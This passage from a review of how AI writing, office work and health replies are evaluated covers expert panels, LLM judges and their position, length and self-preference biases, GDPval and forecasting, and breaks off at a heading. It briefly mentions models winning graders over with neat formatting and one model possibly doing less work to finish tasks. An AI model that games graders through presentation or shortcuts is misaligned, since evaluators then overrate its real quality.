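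Even 0.67 leaves plenty of disagreement, and researchers differ on how to interpret it. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, argue that professional disagreement in creative fields "reflects genuine differences in taste, not measurement error." If so, the reliability formula is misleading, because averaging the judges' ratings loses information. The team works at Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals, and collected about 15,000 judgments from 28 professionals on AI-made images, videos, web pages and app designs. None of the work was prose, but the argument would apply equally to a panel of editors.

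Professionals may split on a comparison because their tastes differ or because some of them choose by chance. Repeating the comparison can help separate the two. Suppose five designers compare two images and split three to two, then see the same pair a month later. If the same three choose the same image again, the designers differ in taste. If the vote is still three to two but some designers have changed sides, at least part of the disagreement was due to chance. In Hopkins and colleagues' procedure, each professional compares each of the six possible pairs of four models' outputs only once, so a split vote fits either explanation.

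There is indirect evidence that raters disagree partly because their tastes differ. They agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt, which anyone can check, than about its visual appeal. For advertising images, agreement on the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 for rough ideas to 0.55 for final corrections, as raters' comments turned to checkable matters such as typography. Some disagreements also seem to be about taste. One rater found an image "editorial and stylish," while another thought it looked cheap.

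The web page results fit the claim less well. Agreement fell from 0.48 for rough ideas to 0.33 for final corrections, when all four models scored between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the drop to raters choosing by personal preference once every page was acceptable. But raters with identical tastes would also disagree about four almost equally good pages, because a momentary impression is enough to change their choice. The results are good evidence that agreement depends on what people are judging, but they don't show that the remaining disagreement comes from differences in taste.

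Agreement among raters needs the same caution, because people with the same schooling may simply share a taste in writing. The MFA writers agreed fairly well, but some worried that their programs make writers sound alike. One said that many students arrive having read the same books, and that the MFA then pushes them to write in a very specific way.

### Paying people to read slowly

Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback and expert-written data to AI developers, built a leaderboard called Hemingway-bench from expert judgments of AI writing. It hired screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and others from its own platform to make over 5,000 blind comparisons. The requests include bedtime stories, emails to landlords and imitations of 1950s Beat poetry. Judges chose between two responses, gave each an overall score and then rated eight qualities, including coherence, humor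 and whether the response reflected what the user really wanted.

Judges who read slowly catch faults that people casting a quick vote will miss. Surge gives the example of a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. The judges also explained their choices, so readers can see why a model lost. One model's short story used four metaphors in its first five sentences, and the judge called it "excessive to the point of parody."

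Surge argues that arena voters spend a few seconds on each choice and reward impressive-looking prose, and that automated graders make a similar mistake. Surge may be right, but it sells the alternative and chose both the judges and the examples. Its results also differ from Arena's less than its criticism would suggest. Surge's top three were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and Arena's voters still ranked Gemini 3 Pro near the top a year after its release. Surge's judges found that GPT-5.2 struggled with creative tasks and that Llama 4 Maverick was wordy and generic, and both models also rank low on Arena's writing board. Surge's professionals, who took more time, and Arena's voters seem to agree on which models write badly, which is some reassurance about both methods.

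### Old and new models before the same judges

Few expert studies compare older and newer models on the same test. Most of the panels described here assessed a single set of models that were current at the time.

Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), who work at a company called Springboards.ai, deliberately included older models in *Creativity Benchmark*. They recruited 678 volunteers from advertising and marketing through industry bodies. The volunteers made 11,012 blind comparisons between the outputs of 16 models for 100 brands. Each output was either an insight of fewer than ten words or a campaign idea of fewer than 50. As in Amabile's technique, the judges had no rubric. The researchers excluded ties and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, like Arena's, to the remaining comparisons.

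The oldest baseline was a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newest models came from spring 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo trailed the group, as one would expect if models had improved, but not by much. The best model, DeepSeek Chat, had a predicted win rate of only 61% against the weakest, or a gap of about 78 points on Arena's scale. For campaign ideas, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the bottom with GPT-3.5 Turbo, despite being about a year and a half newer.

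A campaign idea of under 50 words gives a better model little opportunity to outperform a weaker one, so the marketing ratings may understate progress in creativity. In *Art or Artifice?*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote stories of around 1,400 words, and GPT-4 passed three times as many tests, even though the models were only one generation apart. A model can make more mistakes in a long story, and 14 separate questions detect more of them than one overall choice does. The measured progress between generations therefore depends heavily on the length of the task and the form of the question.

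Comparing results from different studies doesn't reliably show whether models have improved either. In the 2023 study, experts ranked the human story first 89% of the time. In the MFA experiment, GPT-4o, a newer model, lost 88% of its pairs when prompted. The figures are similar, but the tests were too different to conclude that models hadn't improved. The MFA experiment compared models with MFA students instead of *New Yorker* authors, used texts at most a third as long, and asked judges to choose between two texts instead of ranking four stories.

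A proper repeat would be affordable, at about $3,600. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that an expert needs about half an hour and $20 to assess one story. A new study could add a story by a 2026 model to each of the original 12 groups and have three experts read all five stories in each group. The old stories would need new ratings because experts' standards may have changed since 2023. That makes 180 readings, or about 90 hours of work.

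## Language models as judges of writing

Experts take half an hour and cost $20 to grade each story, which is too slow and expensive for testing every new model, so many benchmark builders use LLM judges instead. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried three models as judges in 2023 and found that their verdicts were unrelated to the experts'. LLM judges have improved since, and several public leaderboards for creative writing now depend on them.

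### Scoring one story or comparing two

One such leaderboard, EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, combines absolute scoring with pairwise comparison. According to CodeSOTA, a site that catalogs benchmarks, each model answers 32 prompts three times. The prompts target known weaknesses of language models, such as humor, romance and keeping track of where things are in a scene. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first scores each piece on its own against a rubric, and these scores give the model a provisional rating. The judge then compares the model's pieces with those of similarly rated models on the same prompts, and records which piece wins and by how much. A chess-style rating system called Glicko-2 turns the wins and margins into a final rating.

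The second stage exists because rubric scores separate the best models poorly, as Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* explains. A judge that reads stories one at a time can give two good ones the same mark, but it must find a difference if it has to choose between them. Rubric scores and ratings from these comparisons are easy to mix up. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* puts both in one table, where xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking leads with "172190.0%" and a Qwen model has 87.5%. The first figure is a rating of 1,721.9 that the site multiplied by 100 as if it were a fraction.

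Lech Mazur's story-writing benchmark originally used only absolute scores. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original procedure. Each model writes 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, and every story must include ten assigned elements: a character, object, core concept, attribute, action, method, setting, timeframe, motivation and tone. Seven LLM judges grade each story on 16 questions about matters such as plot, originality and how well the story uses each element. The model's score is its average grade, from 0 to 10.

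Mazur has since moved to pairwise comparisons. The two stories in each comparison share the same ten elements, so neither model gets an easier brief. The judges record how strongly they favor one story, and the software corrects for any bias toward the story in the first position. It then fits a Thurstone model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, to rate each language model on a scale where zero is the average of the pool.

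Epoch AI responded by freezing its copy of the benchmark at the 8 August 2025 leaderboard, which covered 50 models. It describes this as the last release with absolute grades, but Mazur kept giving absolute grades in later versions, including *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4*, and archived those grades only in April 2026. Epoch AI also marks the benchmark "Flawed," although its explanation mentions only the change of scale.

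The new ratings can't go into Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. The index requires scores on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, but a Thurstone rating depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding five weak models would lower the pool's average and raise every older model's rating, even though their stories hadn't changed. Epoch AI is right that this would confuse a change in the pool with a change in ability. The problem is smaller for someone who tracks only writing and can use an old model as the reference point, as with Llama 3 on Arena's boards. Absolute grades aren't completely fixed either, because replacing one of the seven judges could shift every score.

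### How often judges agree with people

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and others upvote the ones they like. Both stories in a pair were written for the same prompt, and the correct choice is the one with more upvotes. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the counts had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to have been posted later, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which left 2,480 pairs.

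The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the story with more upvotes 73% of the time. Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs of stories reached 78%. Asking a trained model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results on its own test, WritingPreferenceBench. The researchers had 20 language models respond to requests in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews, and screened out responses with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of responses entered the test if their scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better. The test has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

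Sequence-based reward models, the standard kind, take in a text and output a single number. The four in this test agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, while chance would give 50%. Fourteen language models used as zero-shot judges, with instructions but no special training, averaged 53.9%. The paper contrasts these figures with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding, but only one of the three such models reached that score, and only in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%.

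The figures usually compared for the two tests, 73% and 53.9%, are the best judge's score on one and the average judge's score on the other. Using the same measure for both tests gives more mixed results.

| Zero-shot judge | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge on each test | 73% | 69% |
| Average of all judges on each test | 67% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 49% |
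| o4-mini | 70% | 57% |

The best judges did almost equally well, and a score of 69% on 1,200 pairs is far above chance. But the two models evaluated on both tests did much worse on the second, so the second test is harder.

### Why the two tests differ

Ying and colleagues favor the removal of errors as the explanation. They argue that reward models learn to detect mistakes, so they fail when there are none. This probably accounts for some of the difference, but Fein and colleagues read 50 of their own pairs and found that bad grammar and incoherence weren't typical of the losing stories. Length can't be the explanation, because WritingPreferenceBench never equalized it. The paper calls its pairs length-matched, but the preferred English responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840.

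Judges also predict different things in the two tests. An upvote count combines the reactions of many readers in one community, and the winning stories in Fein and colleagues' sample often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, which a judge can learn to look for. The researchers tried six sets of instructions, three of which told the judge to predict upvotes, and kept the one that worked best. Upvotes also reflect more than quality, because people upvote partly for social reasons and Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. A judge that scores 73% on this test is fairly good at predicting which stories readers of one forum will upvote.

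In WritingPreferenceBench, the correct answer comes from a few annotators who had eight hours of training. They were told to mark down rigid templates, needlessly technical words and ornate sentences, which are common habits of chatbots. A judge with the same habits might count them as merits. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 zero-shot judges agreed with the annotators less than half the time, which looks more like a shared preference than guessing. But the percentages imply that there were only about 23 scripts. Small numbers also weaken the paper's claim that accuracy varies wildly between genres. One model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry is consistent with 2 correct answers out of 11.

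The most important difference may be who wrote the texts. People wrote the stories in LitBench, whereas models wrote every response in WritingPreferenceBench, and models' stories may be harder to tell apart. Fein and colleagues generated stories with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for 40 prompts, in sets of 64, and used their best reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six crowd workers then compared the two. They preferred the story the reward model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time, a modest lead given that these were the extremes of a large set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting the workers' preferences. Leaderboards such as EQ-Bench compare machine-written stories, so this result is better evidence about their judges than the 73% is.

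Newer judges and longer instructions haven't solved the problem. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on texts that averaged over 9,000 tokens (word fragments), including research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing. Average accuracy was 56% overall and 58% for creative writing. The creative pairs come from WritingPreferenceBench, so the results show how more recent judges handle the same material but don't independently confirm that benchmark's findings. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 53% of the time when it had no rubric, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B reached 64%. Giving the judges a rubric raised their average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports but left it at 58% on creative writing.

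### Position, length and related models

A judge should choose the same story whichever one it reads first. Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two stories in each creative-writing pair and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different story. Kimi K2.6 did this on 10.6% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62% and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7%.

The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average the verdicts. This removes any advantage from position, but a judge that picks whichever story comes first both times gives no information about which is better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 58% accurate overall. If it scored 50% on the 62% of pairs where it contradicted itself, it must have been right on about 72% of the others. A benchmark builder could therefore count contradictory verdicts as ties and give more weight to the rest. But a consistent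 judge isn't necessarily accurate, just as human raters can be reliable without being very valid. Kimi K2.6 rarely contradicted itself, but by the same calculation its consistent verdicts were right only about 57% of the time.

Judges also tend to favor longer answers. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs they hadn't balanced for length, it usually chose the longer story. Developers can balance the training pairs, limit the length of the stories or adjust for length statistically, as Arena does with its style control. With any of these methods, a full correction might also remove real differences in quality, since the annotators for WritingPreferenceBench preferred responses that were much longer on average.

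Preference for related models is harder to correct. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) summarizes earlier studies that found judges favor their own writing and that of models with a similar origin. One proposed cause is that judges give higher scores to text they find easy to predict. Some benchmark builders prevent a model from judging its own family, and others average the scores of judges from several companies, as Mazur does with seven judges. Averaging can cancel out preferences that differ between judges, but if all seven favor the same clichés, adding judges makes the result more consistent without making it more accurate.

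Post-training could give judges such a shared taste. It makes a model's prose more predictable, and if it also taught the model to reward predictable prose, a writer that became more original would gain nothing or even lose points. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They took each family's original model and its later training stages, and had every stage write short stories and judge stories by the other family. To measure predictability, they had another model read each story and recorded the probability p it had given to each token before seeing it. For a story of n tokens,

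surprise = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Low surprise means predictable prose. After post-training, stories by OLMo-2 were 7% to 9% less surprising than the original model's, and stories by Zephyr 24% to 25% less. The researchers then estimated how surprise affected each judge's choice between stories X and Y:

probability of choosing X = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

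A negative b means that the judge favors the more predictable of two equally long stories. When judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one percentage point in the central estimates. The study used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. It also provides little evidence on whether judges favor stories from their own model family, since no judge read any.

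The same study found a more basic failure in a competence check that paired intact stories with copies whose words were in random order. When asked which was "better," every judge chose the intact story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was "more creative," the two original models chose it 95% and 88% of the time, but the trained judges did so only 13% to 48% of the time. Most of the trained judges mainly chose whichever text was shown first. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual." Judges also had trouble detecting when a story answered a different prompt, with accuracies between 50% and 70% even on the "better" question. These models have only 7 billion parameters, and larger judges may do better. Benchmark builders can easily check by adding a few scrambled and off-topic stories to the test.

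### When a judge can show progress

A judge that is often wrong about individual stories can still rank models correctly if its mistakes are random. Suppose a new model writes the better story in 70% of pairs, and the judge identifies the better story with probability p, whichever model wrote it. The new model's measured win rate is then

0.5 + (2p − 1) × (0.70 − 0.5)

With p = 0.73, the judge's verdicts would give a win rate of 59%, and with p = 0.54, they would give 51.6%. Both figures understate the improvement but still put the better model ahead. The lead would exceed its margin of error after roughly 110 comparisons in the first case and about 3,750 in the second. Even the larger number is practical because a judge's verdicts are cheap.

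*Correct Looks Better* (2026) gives evidence that pairwise comparison by language-model judges works where answers are checkable. The study turned five benchmarks with known answers into open-ended questions and had judges compare the models' responses. The resulting rankings correlated above 0.9 with rankings by accuracy, and the judges' biases changed them only slightly. Pairwise comparison also did much better than direct scoring when the judge was weak. In these tests, however, judges could favor correct answers, and fiction may not give them such a definite basis for choosing. If a judge consistently favors one model's habits, adding comparisons will only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

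Mazur's pairwise leaderboard of April 2026 shows how much such a ranking can differ from human opinion. It ranks GPT-5.2 fifth of 23 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro fifteenth. Arena's voters and Surge AI's professional writers both thought poorly of GPT-5.2's writing and rated Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, near the top. The judges' rankings may reward qualities that people don't value. The task may also contribute to the difference. Fitting ten assigned elements into a short story rewards careful planning, and a model could do this very well without writing stories that people enjoy. Separating these explanations would require human readers to compare a sample of the same stories.

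Language models have one advantage over human judges in comparisons across years, because people's standards drift while a downloaded model stays the same. A researcher can use it to grade stories from 2023 and 2026 on the same day. A judge available only through a company's service is less dependable because the company may withdraw it. EQ-Bench has used both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges, and their scores aren't directly comparable unless the newer judge also grades the old stories.

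Claims of progress based on a language-model judge are most credible when the same judge has compared the old and new stories in both orders, has passed tests with deliberately damaged stories, and agrees with human readers on a sample of the same machine-written prose. They are also more credible when the improvement is large, such as when stories used to contradict themselves and no longer do. A lead of a few points between two models that both write well is much weaker evidence, especially if a developer has trained one of them on a similar judge's verdicts.

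## Expert grading of professional work, business advice and strategy

Office work is only partly verifiable. Anyone can check whether the figures in a budget add up, but deciding whether the accompanying memo would persuade a finance director takes judgment. The best-known test of such work is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. It uses pairwise comparisons by professionals, as Surge AI did for writing, but always compares the model's work with a human professional's.

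### A professional as the opponent

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. They were chosen for having the highest total wages among occupations that consist mainly of computer work, within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, 30 per occupation, and each task went through at least three reviews. The paper's scores come from the 220 tasks, five per occupation, that OpenAI has released.

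*GDPval*, a 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, shows one task in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii needs a written procedure for booking the club's on-site housing. The model receives a list of steps and screenshots and has to turn them into a branded PDF that works in print and on screen. The average task in the public set takes a professional almost seven hours.

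A grader from the same occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, then ranks the work and explains the ranking. One comparison takes over an hour on average. In the original study, each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, so evaluating a single model took 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of professional time. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

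Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, counting identical verdicts as full agreement, a tie called by only one expert as half, and opposite winners as none. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, that agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits the tendency of LLM judges to favor related models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading.

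### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the professional's.

| Model | Wins or ties | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | Experts |
| o3 | 35.2% | Experts |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | Experts |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Experts |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | Experts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | Uncertain |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | Uncertain |
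| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Uncertain |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Uncertain |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) attributes that model's 70.9% to "expert human judges." The last four figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and it is uncertain whether experts or an automated grader produced them. If OpenAI changed graders between the two announcements, some of the rise from 70.9% to 84.9% could be due to the change. A smaller problem is that the figures for GPT-4o and o3 may include ties. The paper defines them as wins alone, but the same list gives GPT-5 39.0%, which is closer to its later score for wins or ties (38.8%) than to its score for clear wins (35.5%).

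More than half of the 32-point rise in this series from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 came from ties. GPT-5 won 35.5% of its comparisons outright and tied 3.3%, while GPT-5.2 won 49.8% and tied 21.1%. A model that approaches a professional's standard should tie more often, so this may be real progress. But more ties also raise the score that represents equality. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, two equally good professionals would each score about 60% on wins or ties, not 50%. Epoch AI, which republishes GDPval results, shows wins alone by default.

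If ties count as half-wins, as they do on Arena, GPT-5's win rate is 37% and GPT-5.2's is 60%. That is still a large improvement for four months, although OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. Arena's creative-writing voters rank the two models fairly close together, so a model can apparently become much better at producing office documents without becoming a much better writer.

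Differences near the top of the table are too small to interpret. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.9 points on a test with 220 public tasks, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower than either, at 82.3%. Improvement also becomes harder to measure as models score higher against the same human work. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest eventually replacing the human work with that of a strong model, but the scores would then no longer compare models with people.

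### What a loss costs

In a win rate, a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one both count as one loss. To distinguish them, Patwardhan and colleagues had new experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Most often, the experts judged the model's work acceptable but the human's better. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of cases, the new expert thought the model should have won.

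Many losses had little to do with ideas or prose. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A longer prompt that told the model to inspect its pages removed the squares and, together with other changes to the setup, raised its win rate by about five points. This improvement is useful to anyone who needs a report, but it reflects better file checking rather than better ideas or prose.

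The paper also estimates how much time a professional saves by trying the model first and redoing the work whenever it falls short:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R the time to review its output, w its win rate and H the time the professional needs alone. For GPT-5 the total is about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 without the model. For GPT-4o it is 464 minutes, which is longer than working alone. A model with GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9% and GPT-5's speed and review time would reduce the total to about 175 minutes, of which 109 would be review. As models improve, reviewing work that has no answer key takes up most of the remaining time.

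### The weak scores for plain text

A chart in the paper's appendix splits the results by file type, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives percentages read from it. On plain text, Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time and GPT-5 won 22%. On PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, Opus 4.1 won between 45% and 48% of the time.

The Decoder suggests that models did worse on plain text because they could no longer impress graders with neat formatting. This is plausible, and Arena's experience with headings and bold type supports it. But the gap may not be direct evidence that models wrote badly and made up for it with attractive slides. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. If more of them were delicate replies to customers, and more of the spreadsheets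 were routine calculations, the gap would partly reflect the difficulty of the jobs.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would present answers to the same tasks both as plain text and as designed documents, and different experts would compare each version with a professional's work in the same format. If the model did well only with the designed version, layout would explain the result, whereas poor results with both would point to the writing or reasoning. The existing split can't distinguish these explanations, and it rests on few tasks, since PDFs, spreadsheets and the "other" category make up over 80% of the files.

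Plain text has so little weight in the overall score that the rise to 84.9% is weak evidence of progress on it. If plain text made up a tenth of the tasks and its win rate had stayed at 22%, a model could still reach 84.9% overall by scoring 92% on everything else. Models' prose has probably improved, but the overall score can't confirm that.

### Replacing the experts with models

For newer models, the most complete results come from GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. It uses the 220 public tasks but replaces the expert graders with language models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model works as an agent that can run code and use other tools for up to 250 turns per task. One of three judge models, from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, then compares its files with another model's. Artificial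 Analysis converts the verdicts into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, counting each tie as half a win.

GDPval-AA now uses neither human graders nor human work for comparison. According to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version set the work of human experts at about 1000 points. The current version instead fixes a DeepSeek model at 1600, so its ratings no longer show directly how models compare with professionals.

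In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three doesn't reliably show which is best. Opus 5.5's lead over Opus 5, which is two months older, is clearer at 136 points and corresponds to an expected score of 69% for Opus 5.5 against Opus 5.

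LLM judges may be more trustworthy here than with fiction, because a business document, like the answers in *Correct Looks Better*, can contain definite errors for a judge to find. But a judge can't determine whether a plan would work, and it may favor good presentation as much as people do.

The choice of tasks and scoring may determine whether a new model appears better or worse at office work than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA, but about 90 points above it on AA-Briefcase, the same company's test of longer business projects. AA-Briefcase rates analysis and presentation separately, and Astra's analysis was better than Sol's while its presentation was worse. Astra also took only 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may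 have done less work to finish the files.

### Advice that someone followed

Graders of business advice usually assess it before anyone has acted on it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) instead measured how access to AI advice affected firms' revenues and profits. In a five-month randomized trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, one group could ask an AI mentor built on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, and the control group received a standard business guide.

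On average the mentor made no difference. Owners whose firms were doing well at the start performed about 15% better with it, while those whose firms were struggling performed about 8% worse. These subgroup estimates are less certain than the overall average, but the trial shows, as expert ratings of the text could not, that the value of advice depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A reply that reads well can still leave a weak business worse off. The trial tested only one model, from 2023, so it gives a baseline for measuring progress but not a trend.

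Most research on strategy does not measure business outcomes. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, used material from a startup accelerator and a business-plan competition, and concluded that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, had language models and human experts rank two sets of 60 business models. Individual judgments from a language model were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many judgments tended to resemble the experts' rankings.

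Both studies use human opinion as the standard. Investors regularly back companies that fail, so a model that agrees with them may have learned their mistakes as well as their skill. A stronger test would have models rank startups too new to appear in their training data, then compare the rankings with the companies' survival or revenue several years later, though the models would be long out of date by then.

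### Forecasting as a delayed answer key

Forecasting tournaments get around part of this delay by using questions that reality settles within weeks or months. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March. If it does, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, her score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. If the true chance is 80%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while a claim of certainty has an expected score of 0.20.

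ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, applies this measure to language models and to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In October 2025 the institute reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.131 for GPT-4 from March 2023, 0.101 for GPT-4.5 from February 2025 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The best models had closed about three-fifths of the gap in two years. The institute extended this trend in a straight line and projected that models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

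Forecasting tests compare model generations more cleanly than most measures of judgment, because the scores don't depend on a rater's taste. They show steady improvement in a skill that good advice depends on. But forecasting is only a proxy for strategy, because the organizers write the questions, whereas a company's directors have to work out which questions matter and then decide what to do about the answers.

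### Work that nobody has specified

Kirgis and colleagues tested that missing part in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two machine-learning projects. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results. Another run on one of the projects, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few for a failure rate, and researchers may judge work harshly when it departs from their own approach. But the agents failed at something GDPval scarcely tests, because its tasks fully describe what the client wants.

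Graders considered 89% of GDPval's public tasks well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on an earlier version of the set with prompts cut to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. It did worse than with the full prompts and had particular trouble working out the context. Models also won less often on tasks that took professionals longer. A strategy consultant spends much of her time on things GDPval leaves out. Its tasks don't require talking to other people or rely on extensive unwritten knowledge, and a model can't ask the client a question or revise a draft after comments.

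AA-Briefcase is partly realistic. Its projects span several weeks and come with thousands of files, including chat logs, emails and interview transcripts, so an agent has to find what matters. But the agent completes each task in a separate run and never has to build on its own earlier work. Later tasks may include reference documents, the same for every model, so that all models can start from sound material. By contrast, a consultant who misjudges a market in the first week has to notice the mistake herself or carry it into her later work.

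## Clinician and patient ratings of health advice, counseling and empathy

GDPval's graders read documents that no client has to understand or act on. In medicine and counseling, a correct answer does little good if the patient misreads it or panics. Researchers have therefore rated how warm replies sound as well as how accurate they are, and a few have measured what happens to the people who receive them.

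### ChatGPT against the doctors of Reddit

The best-known comparison used questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers with verified credentials reply. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues randomly drew 195 questions from October 2022 that a physician had answered. In December, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each question into a fresh session of the chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

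Five licensed health professionals judged the replies, with three judging each question. The researchers removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" and showed the judges the question and both replies in random order. The judges chose the better reply, with no ties allowed, and rated both for quality and empathy on scales from 1 to 5. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 comparisons.

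| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Quality good or very good | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Quality less than acceptable | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |

ChatGPT's replies were four times as long as the physicians', and raters often prefer longer replies. Ayers and colleagues checked for this by analyzing the longer physician replies separately. ChatGPT's win rate fell to 71.4% against physician replies above the median length and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. But replies in that quarter could be as short as 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had 168 words or more. Length, or the effort that goes with it, clearly affected the ratings, but the check doesn't show who would have won at equal length.

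The physicians were also a weak comparison group, because they were volunteers writing to strangers, with no medical record to consult and no chance to examine anyone. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports the opposite result for harder questions. Health professionals, mostly physicians, had sent in queries about complex drug treatments, and evaluators rated the information in ChatGPT's answers as markedly worse than the information in physicians' answers. Three to eight times as many of ChatGPT's answers contained factual errors. Ayers and colleagues had suggested that physicians could edit a chatbot's drafts, but with error rates like these, finding the mistakes could take longer than writing the answer.

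Ayers and colleagues' raters might not have caught such errors, because nobody assessed accuracy separately. The raters were also coauthors of the paper, and they were not patients, who may judge empathy differently.

### A rubric for a health answer

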